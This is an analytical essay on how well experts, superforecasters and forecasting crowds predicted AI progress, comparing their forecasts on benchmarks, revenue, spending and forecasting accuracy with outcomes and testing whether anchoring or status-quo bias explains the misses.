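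### Mathematics

In its first survey, in summer 2025, LEAP asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast for the end of that year had been 32%, which he describes as higher than most.

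This is a bigger miss than the one on programming, and a short test can't explain it. The scores may not be comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* covers problems revised since the survey, and Todd does not say which version produced the 94%. But the revision would have to account for 19 points just to bring the score down to the experts' forecast for 2030.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress on FrontierMath. In February 2025, the median forecast of the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with a lower quartile of 52%. The best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, almost exactly the 40% that respondents to a separate survey by AI Digest had expected. The Metaculus sample was small, but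 its median was 25 points too high, and LEAP's experts soon made the opposite error on the same benchmark.

In August and September 2025, experts on the panel also gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). A year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years.

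If the proof is correct, several panelists with low forecasts were wrong to argue that such problems need conceptual breakthroughs beyond the reach of current language models. Others had pointed to the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, and thought this made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became. If FRI waits for the award before resolving the question, their low probability for 2027 will prove accurate even if AI solved the problem in 2026. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right to take the possibility seriously, though a different company made the announcement.

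### Work, revenue and the wider economy

The panel also underestimated how much people would use AI at work, but this time perhaps because the survey gave them too low a starting level. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey had told them that the starting level was 2%, but the researchers who produced that estimate later revised their work, and Murphy and colleagues now put the November 2024 level at 4.1%.

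The panel expected a rise of two percentage points. If the 5.7% comes from the same series as the revised estimate, the actual rise was 1.6 points. The panelists would then have slightly overestimated growth in AI use, and their forecast would have been too low because FRI had shown them a starting level that was too low.

According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies and now thinks that may have been too high. He also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and none has appeared.

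Todd's comparison is useful but informal. It is one panelist's selection, and FRI does not appear to have published a formal resolution for any of the LEAP questions described here. As with the virology forecasts, a tally made before the deadlines will include many forecasts that were too low but miss some that will turn out too high.

### When will AI forecast as well as superforecasters?

LEAP has also asked its panelists when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that FRI runs. ForecastBench questions come from data series such as share prices, prediction markets, and forecasting platforms. The superforecasters' scores are based on a set of questions they answered in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare the two.

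Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports the results of the fifth survey, which FRI published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Many respondents doubted that beating it would mean much, saying that quick access to data helps more than judgement on many ForecastBench questions, and that FRI tests so many systems that one could eventually succeed by luck.

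Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the best AI system, made by Cassi AI (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, which are also too high to show that they were worse than the superforecasters. None of these results proves equality, because the test might miss a small difference.

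The survey asked when AI would win, so a tie doesn't show whether the forecasts were right. The contest was still extremely close in October. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports benchmark scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for the general public and just over 61 for ordinary language models without special tuning. If AI pulls ahead soon, the superforecasters' predicted date will have been a year or two too late, and the experts' three or four years too late.

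Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. AI systems have kept improving while the human standard dates from July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says the comparison grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do discuss and revise them. However, a reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the human standard is the median of a group, which gives the humans an advantage over a single AI model.

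The human standard dates from 2024, which affects what parity means much more than it affects the LEAP forecasts. FRI had asked panelists when AI would beat that standard, and some evidently knew its weaknesses, because they discussed them. If AI beats it earlier than the panelists expected, they will have underestimated progress on the benchmark, even if today's superforecasters are still better than AI.

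There is also some doubt about what the market questions measure, because AI systems can see the market's current price. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was mostly copying them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none, including the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system, reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. Parity on these questions may therefore partly mean that both stayed close to a price neither could improve on.

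Metaculus avoids the problem of the old standard by regularly comparing a team of its current professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on new questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes success in such tournaments as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

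These professionals have underestimated their AI rivals too. In one tournament, they gave a 0.7% chance to an outcome that depended on how highly AI systems would rank in a Metaculus competition. The AI forecasters gave it 81%, and it happened. Metaculus notes that the professionals relied too heavily on the AI systems' rankings at the time, which were 277th and 299th. The AI forecasters were right partly because they had failed to find those rankings.

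FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. These would remove most of the uncertainty caused by the old standard, but Good Judgment expects them to have the same weakness unless the superforecasters can work in teams and update their answers.

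## Which forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high?

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, the forecasting platform whose users later forecast scores on MATH and MMLU well. The tournament had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found no overall bias towards predicting too much or too little progress.

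### The Metaculus tournament

To test for bias, Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the distribution Metaculus compiled from its users' forecasts. Outcomes would be spread evenly if the forecasts were calibrated and would cluster near the top if they were too low. On some questions a lower number meant faster progress, so he reversed those. He found no statistically significant departure from an even spread (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test).

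With only 69 questions, this test can detect a difference only if the share of outcomes below some point in the distribution is at least about 16 percentage points away from the expected share. If outcomes had landed above the median forecast on 60% of the questions, the test would usually have missed it.

The result also varies by subject. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could easily be chance. The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant. These errors offset each other, so the tournament as a whole looked unbiased.

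The benchmark questions matter most for judging forecasts of what AI systems can do. Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all. One set was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that AI training relies on. Forecasters also predicted the number of papers published in six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

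The forecasts were also not very accurate. Prieto used a log score, on which a forecaster gets 0 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread, but the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. When forecasters expected too much, they tended to be far off. Outcomes fell in the bottom tenth of their distribution more often than between the 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasters had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between those percentiles as in the bottom tenth.

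An earlier Metaculus tournament, from late 2019 and early 2020, brought together some of the site's best forecasters and specialists in AI safety. Prieto found no bias in its 34 resolved questions either, but they were too few to split by subject.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* with three collaborators. They asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various things, including 32 narrow tasks such as folding laundry, writing simple Python programs and winning at StarCraft. For each task, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

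Levermore (2023) scored the survey answers six and a half years later, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He allowed a year for a laboratory to build what had become feasible, so he checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years. By his reading, the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to become feasible in that period, and ten had been reached.

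The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that they would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to come 1.5 times as fast. Both scores are worse, so the researchers had the overall speed about right.

Readers disagreed about how good a score of 0.21 is. The researchers look only slightly better than someone who answers 50% to everything, which gives 0.25, but much better than someone who picks probabilities at random from 0% to 100%, which gives 0.33. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers were therefore good at judging how many milestones would happen, but their views about which would come first added little to their score.

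Progress was faster than the researchers expected in language and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Of the ten milestones in Levermore's table that happened, he scored six as 10% forecasts, including transcribing speech as well as a human and giving good answers to open-ended questions. Four milestones that the researchers had given at least a 50% chance had not happened: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry.

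The score is also somewhat uncertain. Levermore rounded probabilities down when a deadline fell between two of the researchers' dates, which made their forecasts look more pessimistic than they were. Changing his mind about two milestones moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The survey's questions were also worded in two ways, and he could score only the answers to the first. When researchers named the year by which AI had a 50% chance of producing a hit song, the median was ten years away. When they instead gave the chance of this happening within ten years, the median was 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that the second wording implied later dates for five and earlier dates for two. The researchers might have looked too pessimistic if he had been able to score their answers to the second wording.

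The forecasts were much worse when the survey was repeated in summer 2022. Alexander graded both versions in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. In the 2022 survey, nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast, and the researchers had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. None could yet have been late, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023.

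Some of the milestones had already happened when the 2022 survey went out. An AI system had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected that kind of success in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the median forecasts had put those four to ten years away. Most respondents in 2022 had not taken part in 2016, but Grace used the same wording and selection criteria in both surveys. The good result in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers forecast AI well.

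### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, invited its readers and followers to make forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI.

The 421 respondents were unlike the panels in FRI's tournaments, and seemed more likely than most large groups to overestimate AI progress. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years of it or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

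They forecast performance on five benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the provided code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports and requests from software projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple office work on a computer, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems.

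OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised several of the starting scores. Where there are two starting scores, the last column uses the later one to calculate the share of the change that forecasters foresaw.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of the change foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
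| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | More than 600% |

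Two of the median benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. They were much more accurate than the Hypermind crowd's forecasts in 2021, which predicted a first-year change on MATH 13% as large as the actual change.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and about four in ten did. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those intervals contained the outcome. That is close to the ideal 80%, but five outcomes are too few to establish that the group was calibrated.

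The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck, because it was closer to the final score than the median of either group that went into it. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), about a third of the ranked respondents answered before o3. The starting score after o3 was also OpenAI's own result, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests tend to give lower scores.

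The outcomes for two other benchmarks are approximate. The RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven problems, and nobody had tested some of the strongest models of late 2025 on it, so the forecast may have been too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year, which makes its first and last scores hard to compare.

Respondents had reasonable arguments for their forecast on SWE-bench Verified, which was too high. They pointed out that companies trained their models to do well on this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start rising. Progress slowed anyway, and Epoch AI could not say why. On Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, some of those who explained their answers cited only the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

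Revenue was the largest underestimate, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, which would have reduced the error by 40%. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated from past growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

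Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the main problem to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.2. Some had expected job losses from AI or alarm about its safety to push that share above 5%.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January, and AI Digest does not appear to have published interim results. A public betting market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, uses one of the survey's questions, but its prices are only another forecast. Traders at one point gave a 70% chance that the length of task AI can complete would double in less than four and a half months. The question resolves on 31 December.

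### OpenAI's biological-risk level

The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models, which could be low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did.

To reach "high", a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with only basic training create a known one. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much language models could help in biology. It says GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard, and compares this result with FRI's finding that experts and superforecasters expected AI to succeed on a virology test later than it did.

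But a rating is a company's decision about precautions, not a measure of uplift. A company can treat a model as high-risk because it can't rule out dangerous help, without showing that people do better with the model than without it. Showing that requires comparing the two, as in the 2025 laboratory trial, where AI gave novices no significant help with the core tasks. The virology test was written, so it doesn't show whether models help people do laboratory work. A respondent could have been right that models gave beginners little practical help and still have misjudged what OpenAI would do.

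A forecast of 30% wasn't especially bad even as a prediction of OpenAI's decision. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. Together, the forecasts imply about a 12% chance of all three rises if the decisions were independent, and a higher chance if a single stronger model could raise several ratings at once. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

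### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In a review of her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, for which she had registered her forecast a week before o3. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was a little over half the actual figure. She had thought that people usually underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical use, the reverse of her own errors.

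In January 2026 she published forecasts for that year, and this time she soon looked too cautious. She expected METR's longest time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, to reach 24 hours by December. The record was then just under five hours. Past growth implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the trend had sped up.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes 24 hours as no longer plausible for the end of the year and gives a guess of more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 24-hour forecast may never get a precise score. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, which supports the view that the forecast was too low.

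She had also listed ten concrete tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them in mid-August:

- AI had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including its hardest problem.
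- It could probably make a simple visual novel (an illustrated story game) of low commercial quality.
- A coherent four-minute video seemed close, and she was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party.
- It could not yet organise a wedding, make a short film of festival standard, write an excellent long text game or match top players at a complex new game.
- It had solved more than a dozen open problems in mathematics, but perhaps couldn't write up the results well enough for a top journal.

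Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove accurate. They imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by December, and by August it had completed between two and four. She points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Progress in mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecast, and even further ahead of the 2016 survey's. The median researcher surveyed did not expect AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals until 2066. If the 2026 results count, that forecast was 40 years too late, although the survey's forecasts had been about right for the first six years.

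### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The gap was largest on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

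AI's effect on the speed of AI research also lagged the scenario's forecast, mainly because the scenario started from too high an estimate. That estimate was made before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project replied to one reader that the high starting estimate arguably makes the scenario's grade too harsh, since AI's usefulness did grow during the year, from a lower starting point.

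The 65% comes from averaging the measurements within each category and then across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published by the same group in August 2026, put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of that rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench. The largest error was now on public concern, which the 2025 survey's respondents had also overestimated. The scenario also said China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

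The people who graded the scenario had also written it, but they had little to gain from concluding that it was too fast. More importantly, the scenario was never their median forecast. It has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, while Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, put his median for that milestone at 2030. (Lifland was also the forecaster who had been too low on MATH in 2021.) Events should usually move more slowly than a fast scenario, so this result is much weaker evidence of overestimation than the SWE-bench forecast by a panel of more than 400 people.

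### What separates these forecasts from the misses?

The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and expected a lot from it, which probably helped their accuracy. But within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no better than those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). Knowing the subject isn't enough either, since many of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel work in AI and their median forecast was still far too low on hard programming problems.

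How far ahead people were forecasting also explains less of their accuracy than one might expect. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast only a year ahead, but the Hypermind crowd's worst miss, on MATH, was for a date ten months away. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts were no less accurate over two years than over less than one. Respondents to the 2016 survey were about right on the amount of progress over six years, while respondents to its 2022 repeat failed to foresee results that were three months away.

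The clearest difference between these forecasts and the ones that were too low is how much relevant data the forecasters had. In 2021 they had almost no past scores for MATH. After Minerva showed that large gains were possible, Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind all forecast the next year's score fairly well. The AI Digest respondents had recent scores for every benchmark, including new o3 results for several of them. They did worst on Cybench, where some of them ignored the trend.

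However, trend data helps only if the trend continues. Respondents who extrapolated revenue underestimated it because growth accelerated, and Cotra underestimated time horizons for the same reason, although she had allowed for some acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel also had a current figure for the 80% time horizon, but before the survey closed, a new model had almost reached the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

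Forecasters can also expect too much when they extrapolate from a short trend. FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and people who made forecasts after that jump overestimated later scores. The researcher who wrote Epoch AI's analysis also expected too much. In May 2025 he predicted that the score would pass 50% by December, and he thought even 75% was reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were of undergraduate or graduate difficulty, but the score reached only 40.7%.

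## Do anchoring and status-quo bias explain the low forecasts?

Anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen) and status-quo bias (giving too much probability to things staying as they are) may both have lowered some forecasts of AI progress. But neither fits the whole record, because the same groups expected too little change on some questions and too much on others. The forecasters' written reasons more often suggest that they knew, or thought they knew, how fast AI had been improving and mistakenly expected the pace to slow.

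### Five explanations and their predictions

The classic demonstration of anchoring is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1974 article. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In AI forecasting, the most likely anchor is the current best score, so anchoring would make forecasts too close to that score.

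Research on status-quo bias began with studies of how people choose. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported experiments in which people deciding how to invest an inheritance were more likely to pick an option if the money was already invested that way. These experiments are not evidence about forecasts, because a person can prefer to keep what she has and still expect the world to change quickly. If forecasters have a similar bias, it should affect their forecasts about AI and other subjects, even when nobody shows them a current value.

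People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor at each step. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew this way. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer, and explaining exponential growth did not help. The error grows the further ahead people forecast. It could affect forecasts of spending or revenue, but it is a less natural explanation for low forecasts of test scores, which can't exceed 100%.

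Forecasters can also go wrong by relying on a base rate, meaning the pace of past change. This method is sensible, but it leads to underestimates when progress speeds up and overestimates when it slows down.

Forecasters may also give distributions that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. They attributed this to anchoring too, saying that people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it. Narrow distributions can make a miss look much worse, but they don't explain why forecasts would be too low on average.

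### How much of the change did forecasters foresee?

If anchoring were equally strong on every question, forecasters should predict a similar share of the change on each, apart from luck. The shares in this table are calculated from the published scores and are not the organisers' own figures.

| Forecast | Predicted change ÷ actual change | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | (12.7 − 6.9) ÷ (50.3 − 6.9) | 13% |
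| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 | (72.5 − 67.5) ÷ (86.4 − 67.5) | 26% |
| AI Digest, Cybench, end of 2025 | (62 − 35) ÷ (82 − 35) | 57% |
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2023 | (64.1 − 50.3) ÷ (69.6 − 50.3) | 72% |
| AI Digest, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | (40 − 2) ÷ (40.7 − 2) | 98% |
| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | (88 − 55) ÷ (80.9 − 55) | 127% |

The last two rows use the scores from before OpenAI announced o3. With the scores from after the announcement, the shares are 96% and 177%.

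A spread this wide is hard to reconcile with a fixed bias. Suppose a forecaster would expect a score of U without anchoring, but anchoring makes her move only a fraction k of the way from the current score S to U. Her forecast is then S + k(U − S). On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, and U could not exceed 100%. If forecasters started from the later score of 71.7%, they moved 16.3 points out of at most 28.3, so k was at least 58%. If they started from 55%, k was at least 73%.

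We can use the lower figure, which allows for the most anchoring, to remove the effect of anchoring from the survey's other forecasts. This would raise the Cybench forecast, the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts, from 62% to 82%, which was the actual score. But it would also make two nearly correct forecasts too high. The RE-Bench forecast would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5, when the actual score was 1.13, and the FrontierMath forecast would rise from 40% to at least 52%, when the actual score was 40.7%.

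The same correction would raise the 2021 forecast for MATH only from 12.7% to 17%, still 33 points too low. Anchoring could have been stronger in that contest, since its entrants were different people and had much less data. But if its strength varies this much, we can't work out how far to adjust a particular forecast just from knowing that forecasters anchor.

The Hypermind crowd's later forecasts for MATH also count against simple anchoring. Each year's forecast, from 2022 to 2025, was about 1.5 to 1.8 times the figure before it. The crowd therefore expected nearly exponential growth over four years, and was wrong mainly about when the large gains would come.

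Narrow distributions don't explain the AI Digest results well either. According to Epoch AI, 87% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome on both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so those intervals were slightly too wide. The figure was 70% for Cybench and 58% for AI companies' revenue, the two questions on which respondents foresaw the smallest share of the change. We would expect this if intervals of reasonable width were centred too low on those two questions.

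### Did the number on the screen matter?

The o3 announcement created a rough natural experiment in the AI Digest survey, because it raised the best FrontierMath score while people were still submitting forecasts. Epoch AI's figures imply that the median forecast was about 28% among people who answered before the announcement and 45% among those who answered afterwards. Measured from the best score at the time they answered, the earlier group predicted about two-thirds of the rise that followed, while the later group predicted a rise about 25% larger than the actual one.

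Anchoring on the current score would have made both groups' forecasts too low. The later group seems instead to have taken one large jump as a sign that more would follow. The comparison is imperfect, because people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and o3's score was evidence that should have raised the later group's forecasts.

People clearly use the starting number they are given, even when it is out of date. AI Digest updated its SWE-bench Verified score several weeks after the survey opened, and some who forecast slower progress had reasoned from the old 55%. The LEAP panel likewise relied on FRI's starting figure for AI use at work, which later proved too low. But the panel probably slightly overestimated the rise from that figure, whereas anchoring would have made it underestimate the rise.

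Hypermind's website may have encouraged anchoring. One participant recalled that it plotted the current score alongside the question, and guessed that this lowered the forecasts of people who knew little about the subject. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU in 2023 was almost ten points below those of Metaculus and Steinhardt. But the Metaculus crowd may have known more about AI, so the display may not explain the difference.

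### Did the same people expect too little change in general?

The XPT participants' overestimates of green hydrogen and carbon capture count against a general status-quo bias. The bias could still affect only forecasts about AI, but then we would need to explain what is different about AI. Anchoring is easier to reconcile with the overestimates, since an anchor can be high. For instance, a forecaster who starts from a government's target for carbon capture may end up far above the outcome. However, nothing in the published results shows that the participants did this.

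Even within AI, the XPT's superforecasters did not always expect less change than others did. One question was about the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard. In Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters' median answers imply that this requirement would halve every 1.6 years. Ajeya Cotra, in her 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive, had assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, though for a broader kind of efficiency. But a later estimate from historical data put the halving time at about nine months, which is faster than the superforecasters expected.

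### The forecasts of spending on AI

Forecasts of spending provide the best evidence for anchoring. XPT forecasters predicted how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these predictions with the figures Epoch AI used in its model of when transformative AI might arrive.

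| | Superforecasters | All XPT experts | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91% |

The growth rates are not fully comparable because Hadshar calculated the XPT rates from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, whereas Epoch AI based its range on past growth. Spending can grow much faster over three years than over 26. If it doubled every year from $35 million in 2024, it would pass $2 quadrillion by 2050, about 20 times the world's current annual economic output. The superforecasters were right to expect a much lower average rate over that period.

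But the amounts they forecast were also far too low. Hadshar cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $43 million to $50 million in 2022. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was therefore probably already below the record when the tournament closed in October 2022. In their defence, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, and its spending was unclear.

Their forecast for 2050 was much further off. In her comparison with Cotra's model, Hadshar gives the superforecasters' implied doubling time for spending as 8.4 years. At that rate, spending would grow from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. Spending therefore appears to have passed the superforecasters' median for 2050 about 25 years early. For that to be wrong, Grok 4's true cost would have to be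 almost 40% below Epoch AI's estimate.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and reports roughly tenfold growth since GPT-4 in 2023. Costs therefore about doubled each year, a growth rate slightly above the top of the range in Epoch AI's model and about nine times the superforecasters' highest rate.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into the model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065. Their low forecast of spending growth was the biggest single reason. The superforecasters' own dates were later still, so they would probably have rejected the model's other assumptions too.

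### What reasons did the spending forecasters give?

In summaries of their arguments, several XPT teams described something that looks like anchoring. One team reported that its lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", while its higher ones were based on Cotra's expectation of fast growth. The team's median was among the lower estimates. This method gives forecasts that are too low because the starting figure is already out of date and the multiplier is too small.

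However, the low forecasters also had evidence that growth had stalled. Teams pointed out that the most expensive training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. One team calculated that, if an earlier trend of very fast growth had continued, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It also calculated that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. The team understood exponential growth, but concluded that spending would stay low because it had seen a forecast of exponential growth fail.

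The forecasters had other grounds for expecting a slowdown. Hadshar quotes one team that drew on DeepMind's Chinchilla research to argue that "large language models are currently bottlenecked by available data". The research suggested that the largest models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, so the team expected smaller models and less spending. Others thought technology companies were cutting costs or had been spending money to show off.

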